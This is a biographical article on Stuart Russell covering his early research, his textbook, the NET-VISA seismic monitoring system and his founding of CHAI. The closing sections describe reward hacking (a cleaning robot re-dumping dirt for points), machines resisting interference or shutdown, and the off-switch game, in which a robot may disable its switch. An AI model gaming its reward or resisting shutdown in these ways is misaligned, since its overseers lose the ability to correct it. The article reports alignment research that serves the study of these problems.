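# Stuart Russell: from Oxford physics to Berkeley and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

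## How did a physics student become an AI researcher?

Stuart Russell (born 1962) is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), and spent the first three decades of his career studying how machines should reason and decide. Since 2016 he has directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre on AI safety.

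Russell was interested in AI before he studied physics. He was born in Portsmouth and went to St Paul's School in London. In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that he wanted to make computers smart as soon as he understood what a computer was. He wrote his first program on a Sinclair programmable calculator, which had room, as he remembered it, for about 21 steps. He used it for small numerical routines such as Newton's method for finding square roots, and thought he could make it intelligent if it had more space.

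Russell needed a mainframe for more space. Around 1975, while still at school, he wrote a chess program and took it by bus every Wednesday to Imperial College in a box of punched cards. The college allowed eight seconds of processor time per run. Reading the cards and compiling the program (translating it into instructions the machine could execute) took about five, which left about three, enough for one move. The computer printed the move, and Russell went to the back of the queue to feed in the cards again.

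The program looked eight moves ahead. A chess player typically has thirty or so legal moves, so an exhaustive search to that depth would cover about 30⁸, or 650 billion, lines of play, far too many for three seconds. Russell used alpha-beta search, a standard method that abandons a move as soon as one reply by the opponent proves it worse than an alternative already examined, without checking the opponent's other replies. He added his own tricks for ordering the moves and pruning the tree. The program never beat him. Russell recalled these details four decades later, and Fridman supplied the date of 1975, which Russell did not correct. What to compute when time is short became one of Russell's main research questions, beginning with the Othello and backgammon programs he wrote at Berkeley.

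Russell studied physics at Wadham College, Oxford, and graduated with a first-class BA in 1982, according to the Berggruen Institute's biography, *Stuart Russell*. He then went to Stanford for a doctorate in computer science under Michael Genesereth, on a NATO studentship from Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council.

Sources disagree by a year about when Russell completed his doctorate. The Berggruen Institute gives 1986, and Russell cited the thesis as a 1986 work. ProQuest, a commercial archive of dissertations, lists *Analogical and Inductive Reasoning* under 1987. Russell probably finished in 1986 and the archive issued the thesis a year later. According to the Royal Society's profile, *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, he joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986, which also supports the earlier date.

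### Logic and expert systems at Stanford

Much of the AI work around Genesereth relied on logic. A programmer wrote facts and rules in a formal language, and a general-purpose program derived their consequences. To determine whether a patient had measles, such a program would use backward chaining. It would look for a rule with measles as its conclusion, turn the rule's conditions into new questions, and continue until it reached facts in its database. Genesereth's group had a system of this type called MRS, and Russell wrote a guide to it in 1985.

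Expert systems, the commercial side of the same technology, stored specialists' knowledge as many rules. Companies invested heavily in them in the mid-1980s. Russell told the Lex Fridman Podcast that many of these systems used invalid methods to combine uncertain evidence. Engineers could work around the errors on small problems, but the systems failed on larger ones.

His thesis took up a different difficulty with rule-based systems, which was that people had to supply the rules. A machine that could learn from examples, or apply a conclusion from a known case to a new one, would need fewer hand-written rules, but it would also need some way to tell good lessons from bad ones. Genesereth's circle was already studying analogy. In *What's in an Analogy?*, Greiner and Genesereth (1982) had pointed to several limitations in the tempting view of an analogy as a mapping between the parts of two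 things.

### Why should one shared property license another?

In an argument by analogy, one thing (the source) has properties P and Q, another (the target) has P, and we conclude that the target also has Q. Some arguments of this form are excellent and some are silly, and we can't tell which from the form alone.

Russell worked on the problem with Todd Davies, who had written his Stanford undergraduate thesis on analogy before joining SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park. Their paper *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* compares two cars of the same make, model, engine and year. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but the fact that John's car is red is no reason to think Bob's is.

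AI researchers had built programs that dealt with this by measuring how similar the two things were. Davies and Russell objected that similarity could not be the whole answer, because the cars are equally similar whether the question is price or colour. They made the same point with birds. Someone who has examined one red robin will infer that the next one also has legs longer than its beak, but nobody would infer that it also has a scratch on its beak, even though the evidence in both cases is a single bird.

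The cases differ in background knowledge, and Davies and Russell set two conditions on it. First, it must be strong enough that, added to the premises, it makes the conclusion follow. They called this the justification problem. Second, it must not yield the conclusion from facts about the target alone, since the source would then be unnecessary. They called this the non-redundancy problem. The rule "every car of this type is worth $3,500" meets the first condition but fails the second, because anyone who knows the rule can price Bob's car without knowing about John's.

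### Determinations

Their answer was what they called a determination, a statement that one property fixes another without specifying how. For example, nationality roughly determines native language, so a traveller can know that Brazilians mostly share a native language without knowing which one.

Suppose she then meets Ana, a Brazilian, and hears her speaking Portuguese as her native language. The determination, written out, is a rule about pairs of people. For any people x and y, any nationality w and any language l:

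Nationality(x, w) and Nationality(y, w) and Language(y, l) ⇒ Language(x, l)

Substituting Ana for y, Brazilian for w and Portuguese for l gives the rule that if x is Brazilian, x speaks Portuguese. Bruno is Brazilian, so he speaks Portuguese. One observation has let the traveller deduce a general rule. Both conditions hold, because the conclusion follows from the premises and she could not have reached it before she met Ana. She will not conclude that every Brazilian is called Ana, because she has no rule that nationality determines first names.

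A determination is weaker than an ordinary "if P then Q" rule and often much easier to find. No theory predicts the vocabulary and grammar of Portuguese from facts about Brazil. Database designers already used a version of the idea, in which two records that agree on one set of facts must agree on another. Davies and Russell extended it to anything expressible in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Their examples range from the exact (a zip code determines a state) to the loose (symptoms determine a disease, though less well than the disease determines the symptoms). They also expected experts to find it easier to name the factors behind a decision than to state every rule.

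Davies and Russell share credit for the idea of determinations, whose logical form they traced to Davies's undergraduate thesis of 1985. Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, reached the idea another way, using a program that worked backwards from a generalisation such as "all Italians speak Italian". The program generated sets of further statements which, together with the observed cases, would have made the generalisation provable. There were about 20 possibilities at the first step and around 350 from each of those at the next, so Russell steered the search himself towards the branches that looked promising. He listed determinations among the unexpected finds, "although perhaps obvious in retrospect."

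Davies and Russell also showed how to add determinations to a logic programming system like MRS. Their example database holds three people. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is Italian, male, six feet tall and a native speaker of Italian. Jill is British, female, five feet ten and a native speaker of English. To infer Jack's native language, the program finds the determination that nationality determines native language, looks up Jack's nationality, searches for another Briton, finds Jill and returns English. A program that went by overall similarity would have matched Jack with Giuseppe.

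The method could also save time. A backward-chaining program that prices used cars with a separate rule for each of 7,500 models tries an average of 3,750 rules before it finds the right one. By Davies and Russell's count, a program with one determination and a stored example of each model needs four steps.

### How much faster does a machine learn?

Determinations also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose n yes-or-no features describe each object, and the learner must find a rule that answers another yes-or-no question about it. There are 2ⁿ possible descriptions. A learner with no background knowledge cannot infer the answer for one description from the answers for others, so it has to see them all. With 20 features, that means 1,048,576 examples.

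If the learner is also given a determination, meaning the knowledge that three particular features determine the answer, only 2³ = 8 combinations matter, and eight well-chosen examples fix the rule completely. If the examples arrive at random, with all eight combinations equally likely, the learner will need about 22 on average, because some combinations repeat before others appear. Another hundred irrelevant features would make no difference. In general, the number of examples needed grows with 2ᵈ, where d is the number of features that matter, and no longer with 2ⁿ, where n is the total number of features.

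That is a large gain when d is small and no gain when every feature matters. After the thesis, Russell (1988) found a stronger restriction in *Tree-Structured Bias*. Determinations often chain together in a tree. A few features fix an intermediate property, which helps to fix another, and so on up to the property of interest. With n features and no restriction, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ conceivable rules. Russell showed that the tree can reduce this to a number singly exponential in n. Since one yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set of remaining rules, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rules. The tree reduces that logarithm from 2ⁿ to something roughly proportional to n.

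Mahadevan and Tadepalli measured the saving from determinations more generally in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*. They used "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs to be nearly right with high probability, and named Russell's 1988 paper as another early analysis of the same sort.

### Where the inference fails

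The conclusion follows deductively from the premises, so any error must come from them, most likely from the determination. A visitor to Switzerland who meets a German speaker may wrongly infer that the next Swiss person will speak German, since that person could be from Geneva, where most people speak French. Davies and Russell made Switzerland an exception to their rule. The rule also has exceptions in Brazil, where some people grow up speaking an indigenous language. Strictly, a single counterexample makes a determination false, and most useful determinations have a few. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance*, Davies (1988) proposed a statistical counterpart, "uniformity", to extend the idea to probabilistic reasoning.

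Russell's own solution was to require more examples. A jewel's type does not determine its colour, because diamonds come in black, yellow, blue, pink and white, so one green emerald does not show that the rest are green. But a weaker rule, which Russell called an extended determination, may still be true. It says that if many observed jewels of one type are all the same colour, then every jewel of that type is that colour. Rubies and amethysts support this rule, and diamonds do not contradict it, since a large handful of diamonds would rarely all be the same colour.

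The extended form also deals with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green when observed before tomorrow and blue when observed afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should conclude that all emeralds are green rather than grue. Russell replied that colours defined by a switching date have a bad record, since anyone who had made the same prediction with a date now past would have been wrong. He thought the puzzle mattered in practice because a learning program that creates its own terms and has no common sense could easily create one as odd as grue.

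A machine still has to get its determinations from somewhere. Davies and Russell suggested that it might deduce them from other knowledge or estimate them from data. They were trying the second method on CYC, an attempt by Doug Lenat, another of Russell's advisers, to put everyday knowledge into a single database. But estimating determinations from data is itself a generalisation from cases, so it needs support from a still more general regularity. Russell accepted that this chain has to end in plain induction, and he agreed with David Hume that nobody can prove induction valid. He claimed only that a system able to notice more kinds of regularity can draw more conclusions from the same data.

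### Agents and expected utility

The 1986 paper gave a practical reason for wanting those conclusions. Acting rationally requires making predictions, which requires some way of going beyond what one has already observed. Russell had in mind an agent, meaning a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. A thermostat is about the simplest example, and a human being is a very complicated one.

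The usual standard for an agent's choices is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the traveller has not yet met any Brazilians and can pack either a Portuguese phrasebook or a book of pictures to point at. The phrasebook is worth 10 to her if people speak Portuguese and nothing if they do not. The picture book is worth 6 either way. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they speak Portuguese, the phrasebook has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and she should take the picture book. Once she has met Ana and applied the determination, she might put the chance at 98 per cent. The phrasebook then has an expected utility of 9.8, so she should take it instead.

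Russell explained the case for this standard to the physicist Sean Carroll in Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage would pay for each swap and, after three payments, be holding the original pizza. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences avoid this and a few similar absurdities behaves as if maximising expected utility. This behaviour doesn't require calculation. A person's eyelid shuts when a finger comes near, which is the right action, without the brain working out the expected utility.

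Russell told Carroll that in many situations a program would have to run until the end of the universe to find the best action, and that a problem twice the size could take a billion times longer. An agent with a real computer or brain therefore has to settle for less than the best action, and Russell spent much of his early time at Berkeley working out what it should do instead.

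## What did he work on at Berkeley before AI safety?

Russell joined Berkeley in 1986 and became a full professor. According to the LittleSis page *Stuart J Russell*, he was a Miller Professor in 1996 and received a Chancellor's Professorship in 2000. He also came to hold the Smith-Zadeh Chair in Engineering. The Org, a directory of professional biographies, lists him as chair of the computer science division and of the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences between 2006 and 2010. From 2008 to 2011 he was also an adjunct professor of neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco, where he worked with Geoff Manley on monitoring patients in intensive care.

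### Which computations are worth doing?

Russell and his collaborator Eric Wefald worked on metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations are worth doing before acting. A chess player with a clock running, for example, has to choose what to think about as well as where to move. Russell and Wefald treated both choices in the same way, because thinking about a move is itself an action. They weighed the expected improvement in the player's final move against the time the thinking takes. They developed this approach in papers from 1988 onwards and in a book, *Do the Right Thing* (1991).

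Suppose a player has two moves. Move A is a certain draw, worth 0. Move B wins (+1) with probability 0.4 and loses (−1) with probability 0.6, so its expected value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If she has to move now, she should choose A. But if she can search further and find out whether B wins or loses, then four times in ten she will find a win, switch to B and score 1. Otherwise she will stay with A and score 0. Her expected result rises from 0 to 0.4, so the search is worth 0.4 before she accounts for the time it takes. She should search if that time is worth 0.1 to her, but play A at once if it is worth 0.5.

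In general, let α be the value of the move that currently looks best, and let p(x) be the probability density of another move's value, x, after the search. The expected benefit of searching that other move is

∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, taken over all x greater than α.

If B's value is below α, the player would keep her present choice, so a search that could only show how far below α it is would be useless.

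In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) used this rule to build an Othello program called MGSS*. It repeatedly takes the search step with the highest net value and makes its move when no step is worth the time. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

As a shortcut, MGSS* values each step as if it were the last before the move. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption does not always hold. Suppose the opponent seems to have two equally good answers to move B. Re-examining just one cannot raise B's value, because the opponent could still play the other. Each step therefore looks worthless by itself, even though examining both answers might show that B wins.

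MGSS* also had to examine all the replies to a position or none. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), Russell let the program examine one reply at a time and estimate the effect of the rest. If the opponent has ten replies, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refuting a move, the move starts with a 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, chance of surviving. After the program finds five replies harmless, the chance is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. The program can stop as soon as examining another reply is not worth the time.

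Russell tested this version at Othello, with the penalty for using time set so that it would play at least as well as alpha-beta. Against an alpha-beta search two moves deep, each program won eight games, and the new one examined 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, the new program won six games and lost two, examining 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, a ratio of about 1 to 60. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger. The saving in time was probably smaller than the saving in positions, since the new program had more to calculate at each position. Russell expected the method to work even better at Go and thought it would extend to backgammon, where the dice can raise the number of continuations into the thousands, but the paper has results only for Othello.

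### The best program for a given machine

Metareasoning also takes time, and working out which computation is most valuable can be harder than the original problem. Russell therefore looked for the best program instead of the best action or computation.

Russell argued for bounded optimality in "Rationality and Intelligence", the lecture he gave in 1995 as joint winner of the Computers and Thought Award. He said AI needed a definition of intelligence precise enough to support a theory, and he reviewed the candidates. Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, which is impossible in all but trivial settings. AI researchers had mostly studied programs that eventually find the right action, but Russell and Subramanian noted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Another candidate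 was an agent that always chooses the best computations, but it would need time to choose them. Bounded optimality is the standard met by the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment.

Russell and Subramanian expressed the difference in two formulas. Let V be the average score an agent achieves over a set of environments E. Perfect rationality requires

f* = argmax V(f, E), over every possible agent function f,

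where an agent function is any rule that assigns an action to each history of observations, whether or not a machine could follow it in time. Bounded optimality requires

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l that machine M can run.

In tournament chess, f* plays the best move every time and never runs out of time. No computer can do this. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best moves but run out of time. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those must do as well against grandmasters as any other. So l*, the best program for that computer, must exist, although Russell and Subramanian did not identify it.

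They could find the best program for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail, where a machine has to read the zip code on each letter before the next one arrives. In an illustration that Russell and Subramanian used, the machine has three reading procedures. The quickest takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the next takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the best program runs the slowest procedure and earns 0.7. But if the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so it earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time and earns 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better.

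An exact optimum is also fragile, because a slightly faster processor might make a different program best. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would match the best program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. Russell and his doctoral student Shlomo Zilberstein had already found such a factor for unknown deadlines in 1991. Their method runs a procedure with a time allowance of one second, then two, then four, and so on. If it is interrupted after the first second, the last completed run had more than a quarter of the elapsed time. A machine four times as fast therefore makes up for not knowing the deadline.

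Russell and Subramanian also suggested that AI as a whole could be the study of bounded optimality, though they said this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time." Russell later pointed to a use for the idea in psychology. He said in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that many researchers now explain people's apparent irrationality as the result of a program well designed for the brain's limited hardware.

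### A textbook organised around agents

Russell decided to write a textbook because the existing ones treated language, search and game playing as unconnected subjects. He had about 200 pages of lecture notes. He first discussed a joint book with his Berkeley colleague Robert Wilensky, but they could not agree on the content. Peter Norvig, a former student of Wilensky's, became Russell's co-author instead. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* came out in late 1994 with a 1995 date. The expert-systems industry had collapsed by then, and Russell recalled a 1993 dinner at which Wall Street people considered AI as dead as cold fusion.

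The book presents each method as a way of acting rationally under particular assumptions about the environment. An agent that can see everything, knows what each action will do and has no rivals can search for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal. If it has an opponent, it needs a method such as alpha-beta. If the results of its actions are uncertain, it needs probabilities and utilities. This arrangement let Russell and Norvig include ideas from other fields, such as Markov decision processes, which operations researchers used to plan sequences of decisions with uncertain results but most AI researchers did not know about. In the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig admitted that the phrase "A Modern Approach" was "rather empty" and explained that it meant they had tried to fit the field into a common framework.

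More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used the book, and the fourth edition appeared in 2020.

The first edition also discussed what would happen if AI succeeded. Russell described his view at the time as fairly balanced. He thought the benefits could be enormous, but that success might cause mass unemployment and that people might lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He did not yet understand well why control would fail.

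### Probability, logic and unseen objects

Russell's teachers at Stanford had considered probability unsuitable for expert systems. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how uncertain facts influence one another, convinced him that his teachers were wrong. Designers of expert systems had written rules that went from symptoms to diseases. Bayesian networks usually go from causes to effects, and the probability that a disease produces a symptom stays the same in more situations than the probability that a symptom indicates a disease.

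Suppose 70 per cent of people with meningitis have a stiff neck, as do 1 per cent of other people. If one patient in 50,000 has meningitis, a patient with a stiff neck has a 0.14 per cent chance of having it. In an epidemic that affects one patient in 500, the chance is 12 per cent. A rule for inferring meningitis from a stiff neck would have to change, but the 70 per cent figure would still hold.

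In the mid-1990s Russell's group used these networks in self-driving research, including the BATmobile, a "Bayesian automated taxi" that it tested in simulated traffic. He used similar models in his intensive-care research to separate real changes in blood pressure from false readings. Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman, who later wrote a standard text on such models, worked with him as postdoctoral researchers. His doctoral students included Marie desJardins and Eric Xing.

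In 2005 Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues combined Bayesian networks with first-order logic in BLOG (Bayesian logic), a programming language for probability models in which even the number of objects is uncertain. A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so its designer must know in advance which objects exist. First-order logic can describe objects in general but cannot express how probable a statement is.

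For example, an urn holds either one ball or two, with equal probability, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If the colours differ, there must be two balls. Two blue draws have a probability of 1/2 with one ball and 3/8 with two, so they raise the probability that the urn holds only one ball from 50 to 57 per cent.

### Listening for nuclear tests

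Monitoring for secret nuclear tests is a much larger problem of this kind. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, and a data centre in Vienna receives signals from about 120 seismic stations around the world. Up to 90 per cent of the detections are noise, and the centre has to work out which of the rest came from the same earthquake or explosion. Its automatic system missed nearly a third of the events in the range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious, so analysts had to correct its list.

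In 2009 Russell, his doctoral student Nimar Arora and others began work on a replacement, NET-VISA. In 2011 Russell founded a company, Bayesian Logic, which worked on the test-ban data. Arora, in *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, describes NET-VISA as an "open universe" model, the type that BLOG can express. The program has to infer how many events occurred as well as where and when. Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA* (2013), based it on Bayes' rule:

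P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first term on the right covers what the researchers knew before looking at the detections. They expected about 4.6 events an hour, with events ten times rarer for each additional unit of magnitude. They assigned nearly all the probability to places with past earthquakes, but spread 0.1 per cent evenly over the globe to allow for explosions elsewhere. The second term covers each station's chance of detecting a given event, its measurement errors and its false alarm rate.

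NET-VISA first treats every new detection as noise. The direction and angle of an arriving wave give a rough location for its source, so the program proposes an event there and looks for other detections that the event would explain. It adjusts the event's position, time and size by trying 100 random alternatives nearby. Finally, it deletes the event if the detections are more likely to have some other explanation.

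Stations that detect nothing also provide evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds against an event are 100 to 1 before any data arrive. One station's detection is 50 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not, and another's is 40 times as likely. The odds are now 50 × 40 / 100 = 20 to 1 in favour. But a third station detected nothing, though it would have picked up the event nine times in ten. That divides the odds by ten, to 2 to 1. If a fourth station like it also detected nothing, the odds fall to 5 to 1 against, and the program drops the event. Older methods of locating events used only the stations that had detected something.

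Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data not used to train it. The analysts had identified 832 events that week. The older system found 69.7 per cent of them, and NET-VISA found 88.5 per cent without producing more false reports. NET-VISA had a slight advantage, because the older system could not use the network's auxiliary stations to propose events.

However, the analysts worked from the older system's output, so their list probably favoured that system. As a check, the researchers used a separate list of 132 events in the continental United States. The analysts had found about 4 of these, and NET-VISA found 19.

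According to Arora, Arora and colleagues (2021), the Vienna centre has since deployed NET-VISA alongside the older system, and from January 2018 all its analysts reviewed the additional events that NET-VISA found. North Korea's 2013 nuclear test scored 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale, even though its location took 12.7 points off the score. Some people had worried that the program would overlook a bomb outside the places where it expects earthquakes.

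### Inferring what someone wants

An agent that maximises expected utility needs a utility function, and most of Russell's work until the late 1990s assumed that a person would supply one. In reinforcement learning, too, a programmer writes the reward function, which specifies how much each situation is worth, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 1998 Russell proposed the reverse problem, inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and called it inverse reinforcement learning. One use was in biology. A foraging bee might take account of distance, wind and predators as well as nectar, but models usually assumed that it wanted only nectar.

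Russell and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000. They found that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. Suppose a woman walks three minutes to a café every morning when she could walk one minute to a bakery. Let c and b be the rewards of the café and the bakery, and suppose each minute's delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. The café is then worth 0.9³ × c = 0.729c to her, and the bakery 0.9b. If she is choosing well, 0.729c is at least 0.9b, so c is at least about 1.23 times b. Rewards of 10 for the café and 0 for the bakery fit her behaviour, as do 10 and 8. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because both choices are then equally good. Seeing her make the same choice again would not rule out any of these possibilities.

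Ng and Russell showed that, in any problem with finitely many situations and actions, a set of inequalities like this one describes all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. Among these, they preferred functions that made that behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 10 and the penalty is small, their method gives the café 10 and the bakery 0. The convention is reasonable, but she may like the bakery almost as much as the café.

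The method also assumes that she knows her options. If she has never noticed the bakery, a program will wrongly conclude that she prefers the café. Russell later based assistance games, his main proposal for making AI safe, on a machine's uncertainty about what people want.

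## Why did he found a centre for AI safety, and what has it produced?

Russell became concerned about AI safety gradually. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which gave him the impression that most AI researchers had little interest in the long-term effects of their work. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalled that by 2010 many people, most of them outside the field, had begun to worry about superhuman AI. By 2013 he thought superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

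He first presented his ideas publicly that November, in a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including an asteroid impact that kills everyone, a cure for ageing and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. He picked the invention of superintelligent AI because it might prevent the disasters and deliver the cure, but added that it might also be the last event in human history.

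Russell was more measured in private. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he expected the effects of powerful AI to be positive on balance but very uncertain. He thought the main obstacle to studying the risks was the lack of a technical framework. Nobody knew how to write a utility function or a reinforcement learning reward rule that would never lead a machine to an unacceptable decision. He suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to start building a framework.

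In April 2014 Russell went to see *Transcendence*, a film in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. He then published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article, reprinted in The Independent as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, argued that no physical law prevents machines from out-thinking people, and that such machines might repeatedly improve their own design. It said the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether it could be controlled at all. The four scientists complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was working on the problem. From then on, Russell wrote, he was publicly committed to the view that his field might endanger humanity.

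Russell's technical idea came to him on the Paris Metro, on a winter evening that *AI and Uncertainty* dates to 2014, when he was on sabbatical and travelling to a choir rehearsal. He told Harry de Quetteville of the Daily Telegraph, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* made him think about the quality of human experience. He reasoned that if AI had a purpose, it was to improve that quality, but an AI system would not know what that quality was. He later made this ignorance part of the design of such systems.

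### What is wrong with a fixed objective?

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People give the machine a fixed objective, and it finds the best way to achieve it. Control engineers do much the same when they minimise a cost function, and so do statisticians when they minimise prediction error.

He objects that people can't state their objectives completely and correctly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning about machines in 1960, after he saw a draughts program learn to beat its creator.

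The textbook has a more ordinary example, a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns a point for each patch of dirt it cleans up. In a room with 20 dirty patches, it scores 20 if it cleans them all and stops, but it can score as many points as time allows by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. More capable machines make the problem worse because they are better at finding such strategies and at preventing people from interfering. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so even a machine with no survival instinct would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

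He believes social media already show the problem. A program that selects posts to maximise clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable, and people with extreme political views are more predictable. The incentive is plausible, but Russell also blamed these programs for the resurgence of fascism, a much larger claim that would need separate evidence.

### A centre at Berkeley

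The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project. Russell led it. His co-investigators and collaborators were Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Russell told Ariel Conn, in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), that the work was at a very early stage but had already produced "some surprising new ideas".

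Open Philanthropy wanted to help establish AI safety as an academic field. It expected a well-funded centre at a major university to make the subject more respectable and easier for researchers to enter. It also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks as Russell.

The funder recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so CHAI would need other money to spend $2 million. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed and some spread over ten years. He thought a fully funded centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year.

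Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 and now lists the renewal as $11,955,246 over five years. That is about $2.4 million a year, above the forecast's threshold, but the renewal came about three years after the forecast's deadline.

The renewal runs out in 2026 if counted from 2021, and it is unclear what has replaced it. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists a separate Open Philanthropy grant of $1,050,000 over two years for interns at CHAI, an amount last updated in May 2025. CHAI has also received smaller sums from other funders, including nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, and it accepts donations through the UC Berkeley Foundation. It held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026 and had planned to invite about 250 people.

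Sources also differ on who runs CHAI. Some biographies call Russell its director, and de Quetteville wrote that he "runs" it. CHAI's *Our People* lists Mark Nitzberg as executive director, Sarah Otis as assistant director, and Russell first among the faculty. The most likely explanation is that Russell leads the research and Nitzberg manages the organisation.

### The assistance game

Russell's group published its alternative to the standard model shortly before the centre opened. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game between a person and a robot, which Russell now calls an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, wrote the paper with his advisers, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell.

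Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what she wants, but the robot has only a probability for each possibility, which it revises as it watches her act. Both see each other's actions and try to maximise their total reward over time. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it, although nobody has programmed in either behaviour.

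Inverse reinforcement learning would not be enough by itself. A robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from a person drinking coffee would try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if no one were watching, but doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50,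 for a total of 51. Her first two items are worth 0.02 less, but they show the robot what she wants, which raises the total by about 4.

### Why would a machine let someone switch it off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same idea to study shutdown. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the person decide whether to stop it.

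Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to her and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

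Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because her decision gives the robot information. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the robot should act at once.

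Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. The value of deferring is

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. Deferring is worth 5 if the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only 1 if they are wrong half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch.

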